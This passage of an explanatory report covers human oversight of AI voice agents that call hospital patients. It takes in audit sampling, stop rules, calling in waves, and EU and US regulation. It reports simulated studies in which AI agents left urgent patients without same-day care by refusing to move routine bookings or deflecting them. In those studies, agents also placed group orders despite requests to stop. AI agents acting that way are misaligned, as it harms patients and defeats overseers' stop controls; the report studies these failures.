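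Michael and colleagues also counted the turns that two Gemini 2.5 models confidently cleared. Of the turns cleared from the transcript, 13.0% were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% of those cleared from sound. Both figures are higher than they would be on ordinary calls, because the researchers sought out unhappy patients and, in six calls, kept equal numbers of frustrated and calm turns. In the other 24 calls, where they kept every turn they could label, the figures were 8.6% and 5.2%. A single annotator labelled those 24 calls, and all the data come from one service in one language.

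Frustration is not a clinical danger sign. A man who snaps "No" the third time he is asked about pain may have no pain, and a patient who is having a stroke may be polite. The study didn't record patients' eye outcomes, so it can't show that the missed turns hid any complications. Frustration still poses an indirect risk, because irritated patients may answer tersely or hang up before they mention something important.

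The study's finding about transcripts applies here too. A transcript loses most of what a nurse would pick up from a voice, such as breathlessness, slurring or a long pause before "I'm fine", so a text-only model has to decide without it. The study didn't test whether software misses these signs as often as it missed frustration, but a hospital has no good reason to assume that it doesn't. A patient's "no" deserves more caution when the question is about chest pain than when it is about parking.

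### Seven errors in ten thousand

Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 0.07% for the escalation part of Polaris, down from 0.32% in the previous version, and classify every error as "no harm". That rate would mean 700 errors in a million calls, or about three on the example list.

How reassuring this error rate is depends on what counts as an error and what the rate is a share of, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't make either clear. If it is a share of all connected calls, Polaris would escalate 77 of every 10,000 calls and make seven errors. If all seven were needless transfers, it would miss no patients who needed a human. If all seven were missed escalations, it would miss one in 12 of those patients if all 77 escalations were necessary, or about one in seven if only half were.

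The comparison with the main model suggests that the share may be of a narrower set of calls. Fewer than 1% of calls need escalating, so if a model got escalation wrong in 7.4% of all calls, most of its errors would have to be false alarms. That is possible, but the rate could also come from a selection of calls in which escalation was a real possibility.

"No harm" also reflects a judgement about the call more than what happened to the patient afterwards. US-licensed nurses and physicians assessed the errors, and the company's retrospective reviews cover transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports and verified safety events. If the software wrongly reassured a patient who then went to a different hospital two days later, the case might not appear in any of these. Higham and colleagues searched hospital records for this reason. "No known harm" would be a fairer label until someone does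 the same for Polaris.

### What a falling escalation rate hides

Between June and August 2025, Polaris's overall escalation rate fell from 3.4% of connected calls to 0.77%. On the example list, that is a drop from 156 escalations to 35. Nurses would be delighted, and they might be right to be. But suppose 30 patients on the list need a clinician. The 35 escalations could come about in very different ways:

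| | Escalations | Needed | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 156 | 29 | 127 | 1 |
| August, if the software has become more accurate | 35 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
| August, if it has become more reluctant | 35 | 12 | 23 | 18 |

A manager who sees only the number of escalations can't tell the two Augusts apart. In the last row, nurses could notice that more of their calls were needless, but they wouldn't know about the 18 patients who never reached them. The escalation rate does limit how few patients the system can miss. If 92 patients needed a clinician, as in the earlier example, a system that escalated 35 calls would miss at least 57 of them.

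To find the missed patients, clinicians have to review a sample of the calls that the software did not escalate. The sample should be random, because complaints and incident reports reveal only the patients who came back. The clinicians should listen to the recordings, since with only a transcript they would miss the same things as the software, and they shouldn't see the software's assessment first.

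The example list has 4,565 calls without an escalation. If an audit finds no misses among the calls it checks, the upper bound on the true miss rate is about 3 divided by the number checked, the same approximation used for the AMIE conversations.

| Calls audited, with no misses found | Misses there could still be on the list | Listening time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 137 | 7 hours |
| 300 | About 46 | 20 hours |
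| 600 | About 23 | 40 hours |
| 1,500 | About 9 | 100 hours |

When Higham and colleagues did their evaluation, Ufonia was checking at least 10% of Dora's calls. If a random tenth of the unescalated calls on the example list were checked, about 457 calls, there could still be about 30 misses on the list.

Finding a few misses doesn't give a precise rate either. Two misses in a sample of 600 would suggest about 15 on the whole list, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 55. If the software had correctly escalated 29 patients, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 94%. A hospital can't learn much more than this from one list at a reasonable cost. It can combine audits from many lists if the software and the type of patient stay the same, restarting the count after a major update.

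Auditors can also focus on calls where misses are likely, such as those full of one-word answers or cut short by the patient. This finds more problems per hour, but the hospital should keep these calls separate from the random sample, or the results will make the whole list look worse than it is.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an audit of this kind on 20,000 sessions with a mental health chatbot. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the chatbot's safety classifier had missed. A language model had chosen which sessions they read, so anything both programs overlooked would have stayed hidden. The researchers therefore also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the software's labels. These contained six relevant cases. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given each person crisis resources. This is encouraging,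 but emergencies are rare enough that a random sample contains few of them, and the confidence interval for six out of six starts at 54%.

### Clinicians miss emergencies too

All of these calculations treat the clinician's opinion as the truth. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt it in *From Days to Minutes*. They tested Sentinel, a language-model agent that sorts readings from home blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales by urgency. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 past readings, with three of the six grading each one. When two of a reading's graders agreed, the researchers compared the third clinician's grade with theirs. They put the agent through the same test.

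The agent caught 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%), and the clinicians caught 24 of 40 (60.0%). One nurse practitioner, who caught one of eight, lowered the clinicians' total, but the other five together caught only 72%. All three clinicians agreed on fewer than half of the readings. When they graded some readings again, they gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time.

The comparison favours the agent in some ways. It could search the patient's full record and typically took a minute and a half, while the clinicians worked from a prepared summary and typically took between 7 and 28 seconds. The agent classified many readings as emergencies that most of the clinicians did not. Two physicians reviewed the 17 largest disagreements and eventually decided that none was clearly an overreaction, but they could see the agent's reasoning, which could have swayed them towards its view. AnsibleHealth,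 which runs Sentinel, conducted the study and didn't track patients' outcomes.

Sentinel's 97.5% is also weak evidence of how many emergencies a voice agent would catch by phone, because blood pressure readings are numbers that speech recognisers don't garble and patients don't play down. On the same readings, simple rules caught more urgent cases than Sentinel but raised more false alarms. Fixed thresholds caught 98.1% of the readings that most clinicians considered urgent or worse, with a specificity of 59.2%, compared with 88.5% and 85.7% for Sentinel.

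For a hospital that audits its calls, the clinicians' results matter more than the agent's. If an auditor notices only 60% of missed escalations, auditing 300 calls is about as informative as auditing 180 perfectly, and an audit that finds no misses is consistent with up to 76 misses on the example list instead of 46. It would help to have two clinicians listen separately and a third settle disagreements. It would also help to include a few test calls with a known emergency, to measure how many the auditors catch.

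A human check can undo a correct escalation. One of the four patients in Higham and colleagues' study had a fragment of lens left in the eye. During the call, the patient asked about sensitivity to light, and Dora R2 flagged a potential concern. A trained quality checker at Ufonia changed the result to "no concerns". The patient developed new symptoms and went to the hospital. The researchers found the mistake by searching hospital records for cleared patients who had needed treatment and listening to their calls.

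## What changes when a clinician must approve or stop a whole list?

A clinician who listens to a call or reviews a transcript decides what happens to one patient. Someone also has to decide whether the hospital should call a list of 10,000 people with a given script, and whether to continue once the calls have begun. A mistake in that decision affects many patients in the same way, and a clinician who checks calls one at a time may not recognise it as a single mistake.

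### One signature for thousands of patients

A dispute in American health insurance raises the question of what a signature means when it covers a batch. When a doctor bills the insurer Cigna for certain tests, software compares the patient's diagnosis code with the conditions for which Cigna considers the test medically necessary. Cigna pays if there is a match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. Cigna calls this process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

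ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors signed off denials in batches without opening the patients' files (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

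One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, which had found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been necessary. A doctor who read ten of the vitamin D cases in full might have noticed that the rule was producing odd results, which a doctor who signs thousands of denials at once has no chance to do.

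Cigna disputes much of this. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says that Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically. It also says that the review takes place after treatment, so no one is kept from getting care, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code or appeal. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

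Both sides' figures could be right. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims, Cigna put about 5 million claims through PxDx in those two months. But the fact that 94% of claims weren't denied doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%. A low number of appeals wouldn't show that either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, according to a document ProPublica describes.

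Several patients sued Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It allowed some of them to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them. The patients allege that their policies promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its doctors used the software. The judge rejected this reading of the promise as contrary to its plain wording, because it would let an algorithm decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button".

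At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied that it is an algorithm. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027. Healthcare Dive reported that the plaintiffs in a separate Connecticut suit, which Cigna calls baseless, seek to represent everyone in the country whose claims went through PxDx.

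A clinician who approves the example hospital's list faces the same temptation on a smaller scale. Spending 1.2 seconds on each of the 10,000 names would take 200 minutes and catch almost no mistakes. In the same time, the clinician could read 100 randomly chosen records for two minutes each. If all 100 patients belong on the list, the clinician can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the whole list is there by mistake.

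That still allows for 300 people who shouldn't get the call, so the hospital also needs a computer to check every record for problems, such as patients who have died, who have asked not to be called, or whose latest result contradicts the message. The clinician can then sign an accurate statement: "I approved these criteria, read 100 records, found two errors, and had the whole list checked for the following conflicts." Signing "reviewed 10,000 patients" would be false and would discourage others from checking.

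### When silence counts as agreement

A hospital can also get a clinician's approval without the clinician doing anything. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose software for managing long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. They sort its actions into three groups:

- **Autonomous execution:** the software goes ahead without a clinician. Examples are booking a follow-up visit and sending a refill reminder.
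- **Clinician review with default:** the software shows a clinician what it recommends and goes ahead if the clinician doesn't respond within a set time. The example is a standard increase in medication that guidelines support.
- **Clinician decision required:** nothing happens until a clinician has reviewed the case. This applies to new kinds of medicine and to unusual patients.

The middle group is justified because clinicians often leave treatment unchanged when guidelines call for more, and a patient whose blood pressure stays high is also at risk while a request waits in a queue. Singh and colleagues cite economic modelling that assumes only 25% of the software's recommendations are carried out in programmes that work through an insurer, and 50% in programmes inside a clinic. If recommendations took effect by default, many that clinicians now ignore would be carried out.

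Whether this is safe depends on how many cases the clinician can read. Suppose 300 cases an hour arrive and the clinician can read 60, or one a minute. The other 240 go ahead unread, which is 80% of the total:

Share unread = 1 − (cases read per hour ÷ cases arriving per hour) = 1 − 60/300 = 80%

Giving clinicians more time to respond doesn't help if cases keep arriving at this rate. The queue grows by 240 cases an hour, so a longer deadline only means that patients wait longer before the software acts on cases no clinician has read. A longer deadline does help with a short burst. If 300 cases arrive within one hour and no more follow, a clinician who takes them in order can finish in five hours, and no case waits more than four.

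The clinician could instead read the 60 cases that the software ranks as riskiest and let the rest go ahead unread. This is much better than reading 60 at random if the ranking is good, but a case that the software assessed incorrectly may be near the bottom.

Counting unread cases as approved also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose the clinician rejects 6 of the 60 cases they read, or 10%. The hospital's records will show 6 rejections in 300 cases, or 2%. At the 10% rate, the clinician would have rejected another 24 of the 240 unread cases. This matters in Singh and colleagues' design because they want to give the software more independence as its track record grows. Their simulation doesn't include clinicians responding to the software, so they have not tested how it would sort cases in practice. They also leave open when an action can safely move from compulsory review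 to autonomous execution.

A hospital that uses defaults should therefore record whether the clinician agreed, refused, or never opened the case, and judge the software only on cases that someone opened. It should also limit how many cases can wait for a default at once. When the queue reaches that limit, the calling programme can slow down, as the dialler can when the nurses are busy.

### How far a shared fault spreads

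Nurses who call patients themselves make different mistakes. They can share a mistake, for instance if they all read from the same wrong sheet, but each nurse makes only a dozen or so calls an hour and may stop when a second patient objects. Software repeats the mistake in every call where it applies.

Suppose the hospital loads a new table of medicine instructions while calls are under way, and the entry for one medicine is wrong. From then on, 125 more patients a minute start a conversation in which the software may use the table. If someone stops the dialling after 20 minutes, that makes 2,500 patients. Another 500 were already on the phone when the fault began, and the software may look up the table later in their calls too. If 5% of patients take the medicine, the number who hear the wrong instruction is:

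Patients affected = error share × (calls started per minute × minutes until stopped + calls already in progress when the fault began)

= 0.05 × (125 × 20 + 500) = 150

The formula assumes that calls already in progress continue to their end after dialling stops, as with the pause controls described earlier. It slightly overcounts, because some of the first 500 patients will already have heard the correct instruction. If the fault can affect only new calls, the 500 is left out and the answer is 125. If the wrong sentence is in everyone's script, the error share is 100% and the answer is 3,000.

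| Minutes until dialling stops | Affected, with 500 simultaneous calls | Affected, with 20 simultaneous calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 2 |
| 10 | 88 | 4 |
| 20 | 150 | 6 |

If the hospital made only 20 calls at a time, it would need more than 15 hours to get through the list instead of 37 minutes. That delay is reasonable for a programme about next month's appointments, but not for a warning that patients need today.

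A hospital can limit the damage by calling more slowly or by stopping sooner. Halving the number of simultaneous calls reduces the 150 to 75. Halving the time until someone stops the dialling instead reduces the 150 to 88. Stopping sooner is often harder, because the 20 minutes include noticing a problem, working out that it isn't a one-off, finding someone with the authority to stop the programme, and reaching the control.

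Cutting off live calls helps only patients who have not yet heard the faulty part. If the wrong instruction comes three minutes into a four-minute call, about three-quarters of the 500 people on the line will not have heard it when the dialling stops. Ending their calls then would spare about 19 of the 150. It would also cut off all 500 people mid-conversation, some of whom may be describing a symptom.

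### Calling in waves

The hospital can avoid most of this exposure by first calling a small part of the list (a wave) and checking those calls before it releases the rest. If a fault affects a share *p* of calls, the chance of finding at least one example among *n* checked calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the fault affects 5% of calls and the hospital checks 100, that chance is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

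| Calls checked | Fault in 5% of calls | Fault in 1% of calls | Fault in 0.1% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95.0% |

A first wave of 100 calls is therefore a very good test for common faults but a poor one for rare faults. It would expose about five patients to the 5% fault instead of 150. A 0.1% fault would probably go undetected, but it would affect only about five of the 4,600 people who answer. That is acceptable if those five hear the wrong opening hours, but not if they hear that an abnormal mammogram was normal, so the hospital shouldn't rely on waves to catch that kind of error.

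As in the audits for missed escalations, checkers will overlook some faults. If they notice only 60% of them, the chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of calls falls to 95% when they check 100 calls, which is still good. The chance of catching one that affects 0.1% of calls falls to about 6%.

The first wave also has to resemble the rest of the list. If it contains only English speakers or only people who answer in the morning, a fault in the Turkish script or a problem affecting working patients won't appear until the remaining calls are going out at full speed. The simplest solution is to choose the first wave at random. When the frailest patients need their calls first, the hospital can include some of them in the first wave alongside a random group, and check both groups.

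For the example list, the waves might contain 100, 500, 1,500 and 2,500 connected calls. Listening to the first 100 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, or 80 minutes if five people share the work. The first wave causes most of the delay, because the hospital can check a sample of calls in later waves.

Software can check for some faults without anyone listening to the calls. In the mammogram programme described earlier, about 45% of the people who picked up left before the end. If that share jumped to 55% in a group of 500 calls, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, because the normal variation in a group that size is about two percentage points either way. The example hospital would reach 500 calls in four minutes. Sudden changes in call length, transfers or failed identity checks can also point to a fault. But these signals depend on patients reacting, and a patient who hears a wrong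 instruction that sounds plausible may accept it without objecting.

### A stop rule that keeps count

A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that pauses or ends a conversation or a whole calling programme. Some errors, such as giving one patient's result to another or telling someone to stop a vital medicine, should trigger the rule the first time they occur.

Minor errors need a different rule, because any large programme will have some. If the hospital paused whenever it found one, it would hardly ever finish a list. If it ran a statistical test on each of ten waves, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

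A sequential rule avoids this by keeping one running score and allowing a decision after every call. The method below is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The hospital first chooses an error rate it can accept, say 1%, and one it can't, say 5%. Each checked call then changes the score according to how much better the 5% rate explains it than the 1% rate:

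- A faulty call adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61.
- A sound call subtracts 0.041, because ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041.

The programme pauses if the score reaches 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), and the hospital releases the next wave if the score falls to −2.94. Between those limits, the hospital keeps checking. These limits give about a 5% chance of pausing a programme whose true error rate is 1%, and about a 5% chance of releasing the next wave when the true rate is 5%.

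| Faulty calls so far | Pause if the latest one comes within | Otherwise release the next wave after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 72 calls |
| 1 | Not applicable | 112 calls |
| 2 | The first 8 calls | 152 calls |
| 3 | The first 48 calls | 192 calls |
| 4 | The first 88 calls | 232 calls |

A programme with no faulty calls passes after 72 calls, and a bad one can be stopped after two. It takes about 39 sound calls to cancel out one faulty call. These numbers depend on the error rates the hospital chooses, and it has to choose them before the first call, because a manager who sets the limit after seeing three errors, with 4,000 patients still waiting, will find it easy to argue for allowing a fourth.

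### When every call is fine but the list is not

Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. Suppose the example programme can book appointments, and the clinic has 60 same-day places. Of the patients who answer, 2% urgently need to be seen that day. Another 4% have a routine problem but accept a same-day place because it is convenient. After the first 1,000 calls, which take eight minutes, 20 urgent patients and 40 routine ones have filled all 60 places. No places are left for the roughly 72 urgent patients in the remaining 3,600 calls.

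A nurse who listened to any of the 40 routine bookings would hear a polite, accurate call and a satisfied patient, but those bookings took same-day places. If the software had kept these places for urgent cases, 60 of the 92 urgent patients would have had one, instead of 20.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a version of this problem with AI agents in a simulated clinic. Patients called during one morning when the calendar was already full. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent had to take a routine patient's slot and then find the routine patient a new one. The researchers counted a success only if both patients ended up with a booking. They compared a single coordinator that handled every caller with a team of 17 to 52 agents, each acting for one caller. Team members could message one another and share notes.

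In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent came out over several calls. In one, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. Later his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions to another agent that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Neither call sounds urgent on its own, but his clinic's rules require a same-day blood test for that combination of drugs.

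| Model, facts spread over several calls | One coordinator | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When callers gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points or less for three models but remained at about 10 to 12 points for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max. Letting agents message one another rarely helped. For four of the five models, teams with shared notes but no messaging did as well or better.

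Missing information explained only some of the failures. In the scenarios with scattered facts, some agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients whom Opus 5's team failed. Opus 5's agents often booked these patients for a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

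Better instructions closed the gap between the teams and the coordinators. The researchers told every agent on the teams not to hand off an urgent patient without a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all the scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and that of Sonnet 5's team rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams then did better than the coordinators, but the coordinators had not received these instructions, so the results don't show that teams are better when both have the same instructions.

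The study simulated incoming calls, using scenarios that the researchers wrote with the help of language models. They kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which may have favoured coordinators. The exact percentages won't apply to a hospital that calls its patients. But 500 calls, each handled in the interest of one patient, could easily use up a clinic's capacity in the same way.

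A hospital can deal with this by putting someone in charge of the shared resource. It can reserve same-day places for patients who meet clinical criteria, show the person who can pause the list how many places remain, and stop routine booking when that number falls below a set limit. It also needs a way to connect calls about the same patient, so that what the daughter said reaches her father's record and somebody acts on it.

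### Stopping safely

When a stop rule is triggered, the hospital has to end the dialling first, because the system calls another 125 patients every minute. It also has to cancel whatever the software has scheduled. Otherwise, a system that retries unanswered calls the next day and then sends a text will keep exposing patients to the fault after everyone thinks the calling has stopped.

Calls already in progress are harder to deal with. A call can finish if the fault won't harm the patient. Otherwise, the software should skip the faulty part or switch to a short closing message that a clinician has already approved. The message should tell patients that the hospital will ring back and what to do in an emergency. The seven nurses on duty can take only a few of the 500 calls, so they should speak to the patients who have already mentioned a worrying symptom.

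The hospital can't assume that a message to stop will take effect in time. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' simulations, agents placed a joint order or booking for a group. One person's request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view when it placed the order only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the check. In a calling programme, the booking system itself should refuse new bookings during a pause, even if the calling software hasn't received the message to stop.

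Next, the hospital has to find the patients who heard the wrong instructions. With a good log, staff can search for everyone who heard that version and takes the medicine in question. That gives 150 patients, who need 25 hours of nursing time at 10 minutes each. If the log shows only who was called and when, the nurses have to ring all 3,000, which takes 500 hours. If 46% of patients answer, as on the original list, the first attempt reaches 69 of the 150. The others may need more calls, a text, a letter or a visit, starting with those the wrong instructions could hurt soonest.

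In December 2022, Askern Medical Practice in Doncaster, England, meant to text its patients a Christmas greeting but instead sent them a diagnosis of aggressive lung cancer that had spread, BBC News reported. The practice also asked them for a form that people with a terminal illness use to claim benefits. About an hour later, it texted an apology and the Christmas greeting. Some patients had tried to ring in the meantime and couldn't get through, and at least one was waiting for test results.

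Pausing would have been little use there, because a bulk text goes out almost at once. A first wave of ten messages, or a single test message to a member of staff, would have exposed the mistake. The correction was relatively simple because every recipient had the same wrong text, so one more text could correct it for everyone. If a phone programme gave wrong advice to 150 of 3,000 people, it couldn't safely send all of them one correction, because the other 2,850 might then doubt advice that was right. Any hospital's phone line could jam as the surgery's did, so a hospital should have staff ready to answer calls before it sends a correction.

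Stopping also leaves some patients without a call. If the example programme stops after 3,000 conversations, about 1,600 people who would have answered are still waiting, and in a heatwave some of them may need help that day. The hospital should decide in advance who will contact them and how. After fixing the fault, the hospital should restart with another small wave, because nobody has checked the new version on real calls.

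## What do law and professional rules require?

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not generally require a clinician to listen to automated patient calls. Some of their rules require a way to stop the software, some require a way for patients to reach a human, and others only make someone responsible for safety. The example hospital could comply with all these rules and still have no nurse free when a patient reports chest pain.

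### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act is its general law on artificial intelligence, and its rule on human oversight comes closest to describing an intervention right. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
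- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system so that it "comes to a halt in a safe state"

The overseers don't have to be clinicians or follow each conversation. One person with good warning signals and a working stop control might be enough for a list of appointment reminders. But oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could expect much more for calls to patients with heart failure. If the hospital pauses dialling but lets 500 people hear the rest of a dangerous instruction, it may not meet the requirement to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

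Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The main obligations for high-risk systems were due to start that August, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

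A calling system can count as high-risk in two ways, the first of which is through product law. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that AI is high-risk by this route if it is a listed product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. EU device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A programme that asks about symptoms after surgery and recommends discharge or review would therefore usually be high-risk, and the 2028 date would apply.

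The second way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services. It also includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that classify emergency calls, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these categories. Their examples of high-risk systems include a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises and software that sends personalised mammogram invitations for a public authority and evaluates who is eligible.

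Software that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category for public services, unless its output influences who gets that care. By that reasoning, a hospital that draws up its own screening list and has software call everyone on it has a good case that the software falls outside the category. The case is weaker if the software also decides who gets the last available appointments.

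The Act's separate transparency rules generally require that people be told they are talking to AI. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* notes that these rules may apply to healthcare products. The rules don't give patients a right to speak to a human.

### When a call becomes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains which software is exempt. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers isn't exempt, and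 the FDA considers it a device.

A nurse listening to the call would probably not change this, because the advice still goes to the patient. The exemption fits delayed review better, because the software can send its recommendation to a nurse who has time to check it.

The FDA also treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a medical device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single care pathway for chronic low back pain if a professional reviews the recommendation, but it would regulate the same software for acute back pain after an injury. Software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a stroke or sepsis and alert a professional is also a device. A voice agent that listens for signs of a stroke and summons a nurse looks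 very similar.

But the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments, a policy called "enforcement discretion." An archived U.S. government list from 2022 includes symptom checklists that advise patients when to consult a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility. The January guidance keeps this policy.

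Administrative software is outside the device definition altogether, as Innolitics' *Is my software a medical device?* explains. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* tells makers to assess each function separately, so one four-minute call can fall into several categories:

| What the software does | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Books an appointment | Not a device |
| Asks about symptoms and advises when to see a doctor | A device, but the FDA may not enforce its rules |
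| Recommends non-urgent follow-up to a nurse, with its reasons | May be exempt |
| Calculates an insulin dose for the patient | A device |
| Detects a possible stroke and alerts a nurse | A device |

If the software counts as a medical device, its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective, but a clinician doesn't automatically have to be on the call.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes to judge these devices by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Functions that patients use directly may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, which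 is a good argument for closer oversight of patient calls.

According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper also suggests testing devices somewhat like medical schools and hospitals test trainee physicians, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use. The comment period closed on 19 October. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it imposes no obligations yet. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

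### How patients learn whom they are talking to

California has the most direct rule on reaching a human. Its law AB 3030 applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. A phone call must include a notice at the start and end that AI generated the communication, according to LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75*. The patient must also get clear instructions for contacting a human. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed these requirements as existing law in August.

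The human can be a health professional, another employee or any "other appropriate person". The law sets no deadline for answering, so a receptionist's number could be enough. It also doesn't specify when during the call the patient must hear the instructions. If people hung up early as often as in the mammogram programme, about 2,100 of the example hospital's 4,600 would miss instructions given only in the closing message, so it makes sense to give the number at the start.

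These duties do not apply if a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" the communication. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) takes this to mean review before the patient receives it. On that reading, a call does not qualify just because a nurse listens live, since the patient hears each sentence when the nurse does. The exemption is easier to claim if a nurse approves a fixed message that the software then reads out, although the Medical Board of California (2024), writing before the law was enacted, described the exemption as covering written communications.

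The exemption for reviewed messages could leave a patient slightly worse off. Review may catch a mistake in the message, but a patient with a question about it still needs to know whom to call. A hospital can give that information even when the exemption applies. AB 3030 doesn't cover messages about scheduling or billing, according to Morgan Lewis. The state's medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, while clinics and hospitals are subject to the enforcement rules for licensed facilities.

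Other state laws restrict what the software may call itself. Oregon and California both passed such laws in 2025. Oregon's bars AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse", and California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a health professional's licence. A programme that introduces itself as "your AI nurse" would be risky in either state. These laws help patients judge who they are talking to, but they don't require a real nurse to be available.

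### A limit on how fast telemarketers may dial

US telephone law limits when the hospital may place automated calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires the called person's prior consent for calls that use an artificial voice, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. The Supreme Court held in 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that district courts can interpret the Act for themselves, so the FCC's ruling doesn't bind every court.

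A patient who gives a hospital their phone number generally consents to calls about their care that fit the purpose for which they gave the number. The FCC has exempted some healthcare calls to mobile phones from the consent requirement, including those about test results, preparation for surgery and follow-up after discharge. These calls must be free to the patient, offer an easy way to opt out, and generally last no more than a minute. The hospital may make only one a day and three a week. The example hospital's four-minute calls are too long for this exemption, so it should rely on consent. A separate exemption covers healthcare calls to home landlines.

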